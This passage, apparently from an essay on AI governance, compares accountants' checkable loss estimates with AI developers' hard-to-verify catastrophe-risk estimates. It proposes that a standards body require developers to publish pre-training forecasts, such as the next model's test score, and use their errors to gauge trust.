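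Accountants also rely on estimates, but most of theirs can later be checked against results. A bank that estimates its loan losses finds out within a few years how much borrowers failed to repay, and investors can compare the two figures. A developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand will probably see none even if the true chance is one in twenty, so the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the estimate was right. Evaluators therefore need forecasts they can check sooner, such as the next model's score on a given test. A standards body could require developers to publish such forecasts before training, and use the errors to decide how far to trust the developers' other estimates.
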